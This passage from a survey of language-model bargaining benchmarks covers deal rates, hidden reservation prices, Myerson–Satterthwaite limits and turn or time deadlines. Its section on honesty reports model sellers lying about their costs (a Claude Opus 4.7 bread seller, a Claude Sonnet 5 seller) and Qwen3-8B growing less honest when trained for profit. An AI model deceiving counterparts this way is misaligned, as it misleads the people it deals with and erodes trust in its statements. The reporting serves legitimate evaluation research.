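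The paper does not explain why 0.6 is even worse. One likely cause is that the score is divided by the gap between the budget and the cost. This gap is often very small when the budget is 0.6 times the list price, because the cost averages 0.51 times the list price. Overspending by $5 lowers the buyer's score by 0.1 points when the gap is $50, but by 2.5 points when it is $2.

When the budget is 1.2 times the list price, the buyer can make a profit without bargaining. Paying the full list price for a product with an average cost would still give it about 29% of the surplus. Mistral-7B did worse than this, averaging 0.23 per session with failed negotiations counted as zero.

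The finding that every model of early 2024 lost money as a buyer therefore depends partly on the factor of 0.8. Overspending is a mistake at any factor, but the factor affects how often a model can overspend. Xia and colleagues tried the other factors with only one buyer, so their experiment cannot show whether the ranking of models would change too. The totals also vary somewhat between runs. Mistral-7B scored −75.98 at 0.8 in this experiment and −89.17 in the main results.

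### Why a test needs sessions with no bargaining zone

If every session had a bargaining zone, walking away would always be a mistake, and a model that never refuses a deal would look like a good negotiator. Sessions without a zone reveal this weakness. They also matter in practice, because someone who sends a model to buy a desk for at most $60 would want it to walk away if the seller can't go below $100.

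It is less clear how many sessions should have no zone of possible agreement. The number matters most when a test combines sessions with and without a zone in one total, as AmazonHistoryPrice does. Only about 5% of its sessions have no zone, but leaving them out would swap three pairs of neighbours in the ranking of 14 buyers: Yi-6B and Yi-34B, Baichuan2-13B and ChatGLM3-6B, and the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

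A larger share of no-zone sessions could change the ranking. If a third of the sessions had no zone, as in the other two tests, and each model kept its average score for each kind of session, Baichuan2-13B would rise from eighth place to first, with an average of −0.06 against GPT-4's −0.10. This rise would come from a single session, its accidental bargain on the Apple Watch, which dominates the model's no-zone average because only 26 of its no-zone sessions were valid.

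The Yale test and TERMS-Bench avoid this problem by scoring the two kinds of session separately. But among sessions that have a zone, its width still affects the scores. In the Yale tournament, the weakest buyer's surplus share was 17% when its budget was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, where the zones are wider. Zhang and colleagues sorted their sessions into five difficulty levels, based partly on the width of the zone. In each of the four easier levels, the ranking of models had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the overall ranking, where 1 means an identical order. In the hardest level, the correlation was 0.62.

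### How many deals self-interested parties can close

A missed deal is not necessarily a mistake, because two parties who each hide their limit and try to get the best price will sometimes fail to agree even though both could have gained. Chatterjee and Samuelson found this in their model of sealed offers. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that it is unavoidable under quite general conditions. Their result applies when the parties' limits are independent and the ranges of those limits overlap, so that a deal is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No procedure can then close every worthwhile deal if both parties act in their own interest, either can walk away, and nobody outside subsidises the trade.

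In the standard example, the cost c and the budget v are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Half of all draws have a bargaining zone. If all of these led to a deal and the rest counted as zero, the average surplus over all draws would be 1/6.

The parties' ability to pretend limits what a procedure can achieve. A buyer can always act as if its budget were slightly lower, getting the same deals as a buyer who really has that lower budget and gaining slightly more from each. A procedure has to leave the buyer at least this much, or the buyer will pretend. So whenever a buyer with budget v gets to trade, all buyers with higher budgets, a fraction 1 − v of the total, must gain more as well. Averaged over all buyers, they must therefore receive at least 1 − v for each such trade. By the same reasoning, sellers must receive at least c for each trade by a seller with cost c, because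 a fraction c of sellers have lower costs.

Both gains have to come out of the surplus, v − c. Averaged over the trades that take place, this requires:

v − c ≥ (1 − v) + c

The right side equals 1 − (v − c), so the average surplus per trade must be at least 1/2. If every feasible deal went ahead, the average would be only 1/3. Some deals therefore have to fail, and giving up those with the smallest surplus loses the least.

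Suppose the parties trade only when the surplus is at least k. The average surplus per trade is then k + (1 − k)/3. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives k = 1/4. Under the best possible procedure, the parties therefore trade only when the budget exceeds the cost by at least 1/4.

The probability that the surplus is at least k is (1 − k)²/2. With k = 1/4, this is 9/32. The probability that a deal is feasible at all is 1/2, so the best procedure closes 56% of feasible deals. The average surplus per trade is 1/2, so the total is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, or 84% of the possible 1/6. The share of the surplus is much higher than the share of deals because the missed deals are the least valuable.

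One version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed offers produces this result. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. There is an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, in which the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. Here v is the buyer's budget and c is the seller's cost, both on a scale of 0 to 1. On a scale of $0 to $100, a buyer with a budget of $60 would offer $48.33 and a seller with a cost of $40 would ask for $51.67. They would not trade, and would miss a $20 surplus even though neither had made a mistake. If the budget were $70, the buyer would offer $55 and they would trade at $53.33.

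More rounds of bargaining cannot raise this ceiling, because the argument does not depend on how the parties exchange offers. It applies to ten rounds of haggling as well as to a single sealed offer.

### Why models can still close more than 95% of feasible deals

Many recent results are far above 56%, but they do not contradict the theorem. In the Yale tournament, for example, OpenAI's o3 closed 98% of feasible deals as a buyer, and most models in TERMS-Bench closed more than 97%.

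The 56% applies only to the example in which both limits range from 0 to 1. The Yale rule gives much wider bargaining zones. For the item with prices of $100 and $200, the same calculation shows that the average surplus must be at least $75 per trade. If every feasible deal closed, the average would be $68, so the parties need to give up only a few of the deals with the smallest surplus. The best procedure would close about 89% of the feasible deals.

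A fixed price of $90 comes within half a percentage point of the best procedure. No seller loses money at that price, and 89% of the buyers who could make a deal have at least $90 to spend. A deal rate of nearly 90% on such an item therefore requires no bargaining skill.

Rates above the ceiling are possible because the theorem assumes that each party does the best it can for itself. Two models that told each other their true limits and split the difference would close every feasible deal. The theorem implies only that this honesty would not last between self-interested parties, because each could gain by misstating its limit. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest models leave some gains unrealised. The small number of deals these models miss is perhaps more striking. This may be because at least one side doesn't make full use of its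 private information, and instead reveals its limit or keeps conceding until it reaches it. This benefits the pair as a whole but can leave the person whose model concedes with a worse price.

The deal rates alone cannot confirm this explanation. The theorem assumes that both parties know how the limits were drawn, but the models are not told this. The 89% figure also applies to one item under the printed rule, and the zones in the tournament may have been wider.

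The ceiling doesn't apply to the other two tests. In TERMS-Bench, the two limits are not independent, and the counterpart is a program that moves toward its limit by formula instead of optimizing its own outcome. In AmazonHistoryPrice, the budget is a fixed fraction of the public price, so a seller who knew the rule could ask for exactly that amount in every feasible session, and a buyer with no better offer to wait for could accept.

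## What do models do when private information is revealed, partly known or lied about?

Two studies from 2026 test whether models guard their reservation prices, give them away or ignore what they know about the other side's. Deal rates cannot show this, so the studies change what each side knows while keeping the bargaining rules the same. A third study gives the buyer private information and compares the models' play with what game theory recommends.

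### Revealing the other side's limit

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had two copies of the same model bargain over one item. They drew the seller's cost and the buyer's budget from $20 to $100, with all values equally likely, and told both models this. Each prompt also contained one of three information cards:

- **Least:** the other side's limit is hidden.
- **Coarse:** a verifier confirms that a mutually profitable price exists, but the other side's limit is still hidden.
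- **Full:** the card gives both the cost and the budget.

A seller with a cost of $60 can use the coarse card to rule out every budget below $60, so the average budget it should expect rises from $60 to $80.

The researchers tested ten models on 15 pairs of costs and budgets. For each pair, they ran two sessions at each limit of two, four and six turns, one with the seller opening and one with the buyer opening. That gave 30 sessions per model for each card and turn limit, or 2,700 in total.

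All of these sessions had a bargaining zone because the researchers discarded every draw without one. The models did not know this. The ranges in their prompts imply that half of all draws have no zone, so models with the least card had reason to be too pessimistic. The coarse card never showed a model that no profitable price existed, so the study cannot show whether a model would walk away after learning this.

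Erdogan and colleagues score a session by multiplying the buyer's and seller's shares of the surplus, then multiplying the result by four. An equal split scores 1 and a failed session scores 0. For the desk with a cost of $60 and a budget of $100, a price of $75 scores 0.94 and a price of $99 scores 0.10. The score therefore rewards an even split, although both models are told to maximise their own profit and that fairness earns nothing.

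Models given exact numbers often reached more deals, but the deals were more lopsided. With four turns, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 70% of sessions with the coarse card and 93% with the full card, while the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. If every deal had the same split, that split would have gone from about 70:30 to 94:6. With six turns, the deal rate of xAI's Grok 4.7 rose from 80% to 100%, and the average score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The Grok models proposed nearly equal splits while bargaining but settled on other prices.

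The surplus mostly went to whoever made the offer. With a limit of two turns, one side names a price and the other can only accept or refuse. When GPT-5.1 sellers made the offer, they got 69% of the surplus with the coarse card and 97% with the full card. When the buyer made it, the seller's share was 27% with the coarse card and 0.4% with the full card. For the desk, these shares mean prices of about $88 and $99 when the seller proposes, and $71 and $60 when the buyer does. A proposer that doesn't know the other side's limit has to leave some margin for error, but one with the full card doesn't.

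With six turns, seven of the ten models scored higher with the full card than with the coarse card, counting failed sessions as zero. GPT-6 Sol, for example, rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while GPT-5.1 fell from 0.77 to 0.57 and Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired four different models with one another, and the effect of the full card depended on the size of the surplus. When the surplus was $15 or less, the full card raised the average score of all six pairings by 0.08 to 0.78, probably because a narrow range of prices acceptable to both sides is hard to find without knowing where it is. When the surplus was over $35, the card lowered the average scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 0.13 to 0.28.

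In another variation, only one side received the full card. The other side got the card with the least information and did not know the cards differed. With two turns and the seller proposing, informed sellers in all ten models gained more than they had with the coarse card. When the buyer proposed, the seller could only accept or reject, so knowing the buyer's budget brought sellers no benefit in nine of the ten models.

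These results come from only 15 pairs of numbers and models set to low reasoning effort. The paper's error margins cover differences between the pairs but not variation between repeated runs of the same session.

### What happens when both sides name a price at once

If the advantage of knowing a limit depends on who proposes, it is worth looking at a protocol in which nobody proposes first. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, extended Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed offers to as many as six rounds. Each round works like this:

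1. The buyer and the seller each write a message and a price without seeing what the other is writing.
2. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two.
3. Otherwise, each side sees the other's message and price, and they try again.

Suppose the desk's buyer bids $70 and its seller asks $95. There is no deal, so they go to a second round. If the buyer now bids $82 and the seller asks $80, they trade at $81, halfway between the two, without either side having to accept an offer. Each side writes its message before seeing the other's price for that round, so the conversation is always one round behind the bidding. In one session, a seller complained about a bid of $1.50 in the same round that the buyer raised it to $1.75.

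The goods were ten cheap groceries and household items. For a kilogram of rice, the software drew the seller's cost from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's budget from $2.10 to $3.00. Each party knew either the other's exact limit or only the range it was drawn from. Every session had a bargaining zone, because both sides could always accept the price where the two ranges met ($2.10 for rice). The models closed at least 97.5% of sessions in every condition, which is unsurprising because the ranges do not overlap and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem therefore does not apply.

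Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself in 80 sessions per condition, or 1,600 sessions in total. The table shows the seller's average share of the surplus, counting failed sessions as zero.

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 29% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 28% | 64% | 46% |
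| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 33% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 41% | 67% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 42% | 64% | 60% |

In all five models, the side that knew less got more of the surplus. Standard theories of bargaining with one informed party predict the opposite, although they concern somewhat different protocols.

The opening offers help to explain this. Uninformed parties opened near the favourable end of the range they had been given. In about two thirds of sessions, their first price was beyond the other side's limit, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew both limits. They later made larger concessions but still finished ahead. Informed parties made slightly softer opening offers than when both sides were informed, and they conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare being uninformed to committing to a tough position. An informed seller can see that a demand is impossible, but the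 buyer making it cannot, so the seller may be under pressure to move first toward a workable price.

The result may depend on how the researchers set the ranges. A buyer who knows that the seller's cost is between $1.20 and $2.10 has an obvious low number to start from. With Erdogan and colleagues' range of $20 to $100 for both sides, an extreme opening is more likely to fail. Their informed sellers also did better when they made the only offer. Together, the two studies suggest that knowing the other side's limit can help or hurt a language model, depending on the protocol.

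### How often models misstate their limits, and how far they believe each other

Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 each transcript and the true limits, and had it rate honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means an outright lie about one's limit, 1 means a misleading claim that is technically true, 2 means withholding information without misleading, and 3 and 4 mean increasing openness. A credulity score of 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically, and 3 means tending to trust them.

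When only one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26 in every model, and the uninformed side's average credulity score was between 2.25 and 2.69. So the informed side usually misled the other, which was a little too trusting.

One Claude Opus 4.7 seller went further. Its cost for a loaf of bread was $1.32. When the buyer bid $1.50, the seller replied that this "barely covers the flour and time," and later claimed it could not go below $2.30. They traded at that price, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus.

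The measured frequency of outright lies depends heavily on the judge. The researchers had two other models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, rate a sample of 640 sessions. GPT-5.2 classed 3% of the seller ratings as outright lies, GLM 5.2 13% and Claude Fable 5 25%. One of the human authors then rated 20 sessions, giving exactly the same score as Claude Fable 5 in 56% of ratings and as GPT-5.2 in 27%. This suggests that 3% is too low, but the sample is small, and the researchers had chosen 15 of the 20 sessions because the judges disagreed about them. The judges agreed more on which models were less honest, and both GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 rated Claude Opus 4.7 lowest overall.

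Lying did not reliably help the informed parties, since those in the table misled their counterparts and still got the smaller share. To measure the messages' effect, the researchers removed them from GPT-5.2's sessions. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell by roughly half and the uninformed seller's stayed almost the same, so most of the effect came from the prices.

A lie can also prevent a deal. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' sessions, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a budget of $26.60. The buyer offered $25. The seller noted in its private reasoning that this would earn it $2.60, but told the buyer that $25 was below its cost and asked for $34. The buyer concluded in its own private reasoning that the seller's cost was probably above $25, and raised its offer to $26. The seller had the last turn and could only accept or refuse. It refused, again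 saying that the offer was below its cost, and gave up a profit of $3.60. This is a single session, so it does not show how often lies prevent deals.

Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, became less honest when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained it to maximise its own share of the surplus, even though they did not reward deception. The honesty rating fell by about 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. One trained seller got an average price slightly above the untrained buyer's budget.

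Messages mattered more for these trained models. Without them, one trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage. A trained seller kept demanding high prices, but in the setting where only the buyer knew both limits, its deal rate fell from 63% with messages to 2.5% without them. Its messages had apparently persuaded buyers to accept prices that they refused when they saw only the numbers.

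### Offers that reveal what kind of buyer is bidding

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the secret is how many units the buyer can resell, rather than a price as in the tests so far. The buyer is a shop that sells goods for $60 each, and each unit costs the supplier $30. The shop's demand is either high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. Only the shop knows which, and the supplier considers the two equally likely. Each offer specifies a quantity and a total payment. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds, each with one offer and a reply.

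With a high-demand buyer, the most profitable order is 80 units, which creates a surplus of about $2,161; with a low-demand buyer, it is 40 units, which creates about $961. A high-demand buyer might therefore pretend to have low demand, so that the seller asks for part of the smaller surplus. Offers are *separating* if each type of buyer makes a different one and neither would gain by copying the other. The seller can then tell the buyer's type from the offer, which is impossible if both types make the same one.

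Whether a buyer profits from misstating its demand depends on how costly delay is for each side. Suppose the buyer makes the first offer and both sides value profit at 0.9 times as much if it comes one round later. In equilibrium, a high-demand buyer orders 80 units for about $3,424 and earns $1,137, while a low-demand buyer orders 40 units for about $1,655. If the high-demand buyer copied the smaller order, it would sell all 40 units for $2,400 and earn $745. It therefore does better by ordering honestly, and the two types can be told apart by their orders at no cost.

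Now suppose the buyer loses much more from delay, so that a profit one round later is worth only 0.4 times as much to it. The seller can demand more, and a high-demand buyer's profit from being honest falls to $338. It would earn $390 by copying the low-demand buyer's order of 40 units, so it now gains by pretending to have low demand. To prove that its demand is low, a low-demand buyer has to order about 38.3 units, slightly less than it wants. A high-demand buyer would not gain by copying that smaller order.

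Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with this equilibrium. Their main study has 2,160 sessions, in each of which a model bargained with itself. The prompts gave both sides all the formulas and probabilities but did not say which offers to make.

| | Models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds to a deal | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
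| Share after counting the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Model buyers who made the first offer came close to the equilibrium quantities, asking for an average of 77.8 units when their demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Model sellers who made the first offer were further from equilibrium. In equilibrium, the seller starts with an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer in the second round. The model sellers instead proposed an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the best quantities for the two types of buyer.

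The models also pretended at the wrong times. Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify the buyers' messages and private reasoning. High-demand buyers, the type with something to hide, posed as low-demand ones in an average of 14% of their turns, compared with 1% for the reverse. But they did this least, in 9% of turns, when delay reduced their payoff most, which is when the equilibrium gives them the strongest incentive to pretend. They did it in 18% of turns when both sides were equally patient and honesty had the higher payoff. Because a single model classified the transcripts, the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

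The weakest models could not reliably tell whether a contract made money, which matters more than how they handled separating offers. In GPT-4o-mini's sessions, one side or the other violated its limit in 36% of deals, while the strongest model from each company had no violations.

### Does hiding a number in the prompt keep it hidden?

Researchers usually call a reservation price private because it appears in only one model's prompt. The software does not pass the price to the other model, but the model that has it can still reveal it.

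Models sometimes disclose their private costs outright. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' sessions, a GPT-5.2 seller of bananas wrote that "$1.20 is my bare-minimum," which was exactly its cost. The buyer still raised its bid from $1.40 to $1.55, and they traded at that price. The buyer may have treated the figure as a bluff, and a disclosed limit helps the other side only if it accepts the number and uses it.

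A model can also reveal its limit while trying to sound tough. The buyer of the $2.30 loaf had a budget of $2.64 and told the seller that it could get bread elsewhere "for under $2.65." The prompt made this mistake more likely because it defined the buyer's limit as the price at which it could always buy on the open market, so any accurate statement about that alternative would reveal the limit.

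None of the three studies reports how often models state their exact reservation price. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' sample of 640 sessions, 81% of GPT-5.2's honesty ratings for sellers were 0 or 1, so by its standard at most 19% of the sellers could have been open about their limits. Liang and Xu's buyers revealed their demand far more freely. On average, high-demand buyers said outright that their demand was high in 27% of their turns, truthfully implied it in another 21% and claimed the opposite in only 4%. For low-demand buyers, who often benefit from being believed, the figures were 21%, 31% and 1%.

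The prompts did not forbid revealing private information. Liang and Xu's buyer prompt describes the demand type as a "private advantage" but never tells the buyer to keep it secret. Only the seller's prompt explains that the other side sees its messages but not its reasoning, even though the buyer has the secret. Erdogan and colleagues tell both sides to keep their private reasoning out of their messages but let them decide what to disclose. A test that doesn't ask for secrecy partly measures whether a model thinks to keep information secret without being told.

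Banning models from stating the number would not keep it private, because offers can reveal it too. In another of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' sessions, an untrained Qwen3-8B buyer had a budget of $6.17 for five kilograms of salt. Its message mentioned only "a fair price" and "a good middle ground," so a filter searching messages for the budget would have found nothing, but its opening bid was $6.17. The seller asked for $5.50 in the same round, so they traded at the midpoint of about $5.84, and the buyer kept only 20% of the surplus.

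Liang and Xu removed the messages entirely in another 2,160 sessions. The deal rate fell only slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the average split of the surplus hardly changed. Even without messages, a buyer that asks for 78 units reveals whether its demand is high or low, since those are the only two possibilities.

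## What does a turn limit do to the bargaining?

Bargaining tests stop a session after a fixed number of turns or rounds, because two models that made no concessions could otherwise continue forever. The limit also affects the price, since it determines which side makes the last offer that the other can still accept.

### Working back from the last turn

Suppose a buyer and seller both know that a deal would create a $100 surplus, and they take turns proposing how to split it. Each turn of delay makes any gain worth 10% less, and if the turns run out, both get nothing. Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, which means starting from the last turn and working back.

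- With one offer allowed, the other side can only accept or get nothing, so the proposer can keep practically all of the $100.
- With two, the side that hears the first offer can refuse it, make the last offer and gain $100 a turn later. That is worth $90 now, so the first proposer has to give up $90 and keeps $10.
- With three, refusing the first offer leads to the two-offer game, where the side that refused would keep $10. That is worth $9 now, so the first proposer keeps $91.
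- With four, refusing leads to the three-offer game and $91, which is worth $81.90 now. The first proposer keeps $18.10.

The first proposer's gain is always $100 minus 0.9 times what the first proposer would get in a game with one fewer offer. As the game gets longer, the gain swings less and approaches $52.63, the first proposer's share in Rubinstein's game with no deadline. The swings shrink slowly, so the first proposer still gets about $34 with ten offers and about $69 with eleven.

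If delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal, the swings don't shrink. Whoever makes the last offer the other side can answer can demand the whole surplus, however many turns come before it. This applies to most of the price tests for language models, which score a deal in the last round the same as a deal in the first.

Making the last offer is worth less when the other side's limit is hidden. Suppose the desk's buyer, with a budget of $100, makes the last offer but knows only that the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The seller accepts an offer of p with probability p/100, and the buyer then gains 100 − p. The expected gain, (100 − p) × p/100, is highest at $50, where it is $25. A buyer who knew the cost would offer that amount and gain $50 on average, so not knowing it halves the value of the last offer. It also prevents some deals, since a seller whose cost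 is $60 refuses the $50 and the pair loses a surplus of $40.

This fits the results of Erdogan and colleagues' two-turn sessions. When GPT-5.1 made the only offer, it took much less of the surplus if it did not know the other side's limit.

### The buyer's unused advantage in AmazonHistoryPrice

An AmazonHistoryPrice session ends after the seller's move in the final round, so a SELL at that point comes too late for the buyer to accept. The seller's only useful move is to accept the buyer's last BUY. The buyer therefore makes the last offer that can be accepted, and a deal at a given price is worth the same in every round. If both sides knew each other's limits and reasoned backward from the final round, the buyer would pay no more than the seller's cost, which is $14.99 for the memory card.

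Yet all 14 models lost money as buyers. Not knowing the cost could explain a small gain but not a loss, because a buyer only needs to know its own budget to avoid losing money. Their high opening bids also suggest they were not planning for a last offer. A buyer that expected to make the last offer would start low and save its highest bid for the end. OG-Narrator, whose bids rise with the round number, did far better.

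The prompts gave the models little help with such planning. Xia and colleagues stated the limit once, at the start, and never told the models how many turns were left or who would move last. The prompts also said "turns" to mean rounds, which was ambiguous. If the limit was five, as seems likely, a buyer could have taken this to mean five moves in total, of which it would make the first, third and fifth. The seller would then make the last offer that could be answered, on the fourth move, and would appear to have the advantage.

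The advantage also helps little against a seller who misjudges its own position. In one published conversation, Llama-2-70b bid $350, $375, $385 and $385 again for a Dell monitor that had cost the ChatGPT seller $237.99. The seller rejected the first three bids after noting privately, and wrongly, that they were below its cost. It quit after the fourth, giving up a profit of $147. The buyer's budget was only $323.99, so it would have taken a loss if the seller had accepted any of these bids.

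### What counts as a turn, and what the models know about the limit

A limit of ten can allow much more bargaining in one test than in another. In the Yale test, Bergemann and colleagues allow three commands per turn, so a model can reject an offer, make a new one and send a message in the same turn. In AmazonHistoryPrice, a rejection takes up the whole turn, so a seller who rejects every bid uses up the rounds without ever giving the buyer a formal offer to accept.

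*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) counts only the seller's decisions toward its turn limit. A language model sells a bundle of car options to a simulated buyer and has five chances to make an offer, accept the buyer's latest counteroffer or walk away. The buyer can respond to the fifth offer, so here the seller can make the last offer that can be accepted.

The table compares the limits. For the Yale test and TERMS-Bench, the last column assumes that a round is one move by each side.

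| Test | Limit | Who makes the last answerable offer |
|---|---|---|
| AmazonHistoryPrice | Unpublished, probably 5 rounds (6 in Liu and colleagues' version) | Buyer |
| Yale test | 10 rounds, up to three commands per turn | Buyer |
| TERMS-Bench | 10 alternating rounds | Whoever opens |
| PrefBench | 5 seller decisions | Seller |
| Erdogan and colleagues | 2, 4 or 6 turns | Whoever opens |
| Liang and Xu | 10 rounds, each with one offer and one reply | Whoever does not open |
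| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | 6 rounds of simultaneous prices | Neither |
| *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* | 7 messages in total, 3 per buyer | Seller |

A deadline can only influence a model that knows about it. Before every decision, PrefBench shows the seller the current round and the number of turns left. The formal description of TERMS-Bench treats the rules for ending a session as known to both sides. The published outline of the Yale prompt does not list the number of rounds. If the Yale models did not know they had ten rounds, the logic of the last offer would not apply to them.

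Knowing the turn limit is not enough to bargain well, however. Lei's language models closed more than 99% of their sessions, but even the best earned less than half the average profit of a simple concession rule. Waiting can reduce the seller's profit in PrefBench because the buyer's hidden willingness to pay falls during the session, faster for impatient buyers, but the concession rule faced the same buyers.

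In AmazonHistoryPrice, the Yale test, TERMS-Bench and PrefBench, running out of turns earns zero, the same as quitting. On the last turn, a party should therefore accept any price better than its limit. When no price suits both sides, a model that infers this and quits in round three earns zero, but so does one that never infers it and refuses bad prices until the turns run out in round ten. A correct "no deal" is therefore weak evidence that a model inferred that no deal was possible, unless researchers also record how the session ended.

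### When the limit is in seconds

Bargaining in shops and markets rarely has a turn limit. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) compares limits in turns with limits in seconds, using hiring negotiations instead of sales. A manager and a candidate, both played by the same model, negotiate seven topics, including salary, holidays and start date. Each has a private table showing how many points each option is worth, and each can leave for an alternative worth 4,500 points.

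The main model was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT in November 2025. With limits of five to nine turns, it reached agreement in 98% to 100% of talks. Five of the 500 talks ended without agreement, and in each of them one side chose its alternative to a deal before the turns ran out.

The researchers then replaced the turn limit with a deadline of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words per minute, so a typical message of 93 words took 37 seconds. Both agents had this rate but no clock. They agreed in 12 of 300 talks (4%) when they were given the deadline only at the start, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when each incoming message also showed the seconds left.

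The countdown raised the share of offers that the other side accepted from 0.6% to 4.5% but hardly changed the value of the offers. Neither a shortage of messages nor poor offers explains the 4% agreement rate. The agents exchanged an average of 6.7 messages before the talks ended, while five were enough for 99% agreement under a turn limit. The last offers were worth an average of 19,476 points to the two sides together, more than twice the 9,000 from their alternatives.

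Sehgal and colleagues caution that the two kinds of limit are not a matched comparison. With a turn limit, a long message uses no more of the limit than a short one, and there is no elapsed time to estimate. The 4% also depends on the chosen deadlines. When the researchers removed the simulated speaking time, the agreement rate with a 30-second deadline was 1% without a countdown and 84% with one. With deadlines of 120 seconds or more, it was about 100% with or without a countdown.

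The countdown's effect varied widely among the other models. It raised GPT-4.1's agreement rate from 45% to 72%, but made no difference to Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, which stayed at about 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal with or without the countdown, so its results are weak evidence of how well it tracks time. Only five of the ten comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Reasoning also uses up negotiating time. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of private reasoning per message and averaged only 2.5 messages per talk.

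### Why a countdown helps

The researchers also tried a reminder without numbers, which told the agents at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. It produced more agreements than the countdown did. GPT-5.1-chat-latest could evidently speed up when told to, so its problem was at least partly that it didn't respond to a deadline it knew about by accepting an offer, rather than that it couldn't keep track of time.

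In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested two further explanations on three models. One was that the agents had forgotten the deadline, so one version of the test repeated the total time, but not the time left, at every turn. The other was that nobody had asked the agents to keep track, so another version told them to calculate the time left before each move. The arrows in the table run from the agreement rate when the deadline was announced once to the rate with the added instruction.

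| Version | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time repeated every turn | 40% → 47% | 2% → 7% | 19% → 16% |
| Told to calculate the time left | 43% → 56% | 2% → 36% | 16% → 14% |
| Countdown, for comparison | 68–70% | 23–24% | 28–35% |

Repeating the deadline helped two of the models a little. Calculating the time left helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, but had no effect on GPT-5-mini.

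The formula in the instruction may explain part of this difference. Agents were to estimate the elapsed time by dividing the number of words exchanged so far by 2.5 words per second, which ignores the time spent on private reasoning. In the original experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1-chat-latest exchanged a little over 600 words per talk, or about 250 seconds by the formula, which is close to the real limits. GPT-5-mini exchanged only 378 words, because it wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each message. By the formula, 151 seconds would have passed when its talks ended, so it would have seemed to have plenty of time left.

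This can't be the whole explanation. Without the simulated speaking time, GPT-5-mini reached agreement in 95% to 98% of talks when it was told the deadline once, but in only 21% to 60% when it also had to calculate the time left. Sehgal and colleagues do not claim to know why the same instruction helps one model and harms another. They tried few wordings, and a second, harder hiring scenario produced almost no agreements with or without a countdown.

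A turn limit in a price test removes one difficulty of real deadlines, which is keeping track of time. A model can count turns from the transcript, but the transcript does not show how many seconds have passed. A near-perfect deal rate in ten rounds therefore does not predict how the same model would do in the last minute of an online sale.

### How people behave near a deadline

In the game that began this line of bargaining theory, the two sides agree on the first offer, so they never reach the deadline, even though it determines the terms. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* that people's agreements instead cluster just before the deadline.

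Hidden limits may be one reason. If an early concession suggests that a party could concede more, each side gains by holding out until waiting longer risks losing the deal. This works as long as both sides notice when time is nearly up. The agents with no countdown held out in much the same way and then failed to accept in time.

Sehgal and colleagues had no human participants, so their results don't show that people would have closed the deals the models lost. People who hear a deadline once and have no clock might also run over it. The condition with a countdown is closer to ordinary life, where most negotiators can check the time.

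In the Yale tournament, sessions ended after an average of about six or seven of the ten rounds. This doesn't look like a rush at the deadline, although some sessions may have had one.

### When there are too few turns for every buyer

When a model bargains with a single counterpart, an unused turn has no value. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, from July 2026, gives unused turns value by having one seller negotiate with three buyers at once. The seller can send each buyer up to three messages but only seven in total, so it has to choose which buyers get fewer.

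The three buyers cannot see each other's conversations. One has a budget of 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%, in random order. All three open with bids of 25–30% of the list price, so the seller cannot tell from the first bids who has the largest budget. The seller has to find that buyer by naming prices and watching who raises their bid.

The seller knows all the message limits. Before each move, it sees how many messages remain and every buyer's past bids. It can accept any bid from a buyer who is still active. A conversation closes after the seller's third message to that buyer, so the seller can't accept a counteroffer to that message. The seller scores 0 if it runs out of messages and −1 if it offers or accepts a price below cost. A deal scores (price − cost) / (list price − cost), capped at 1.

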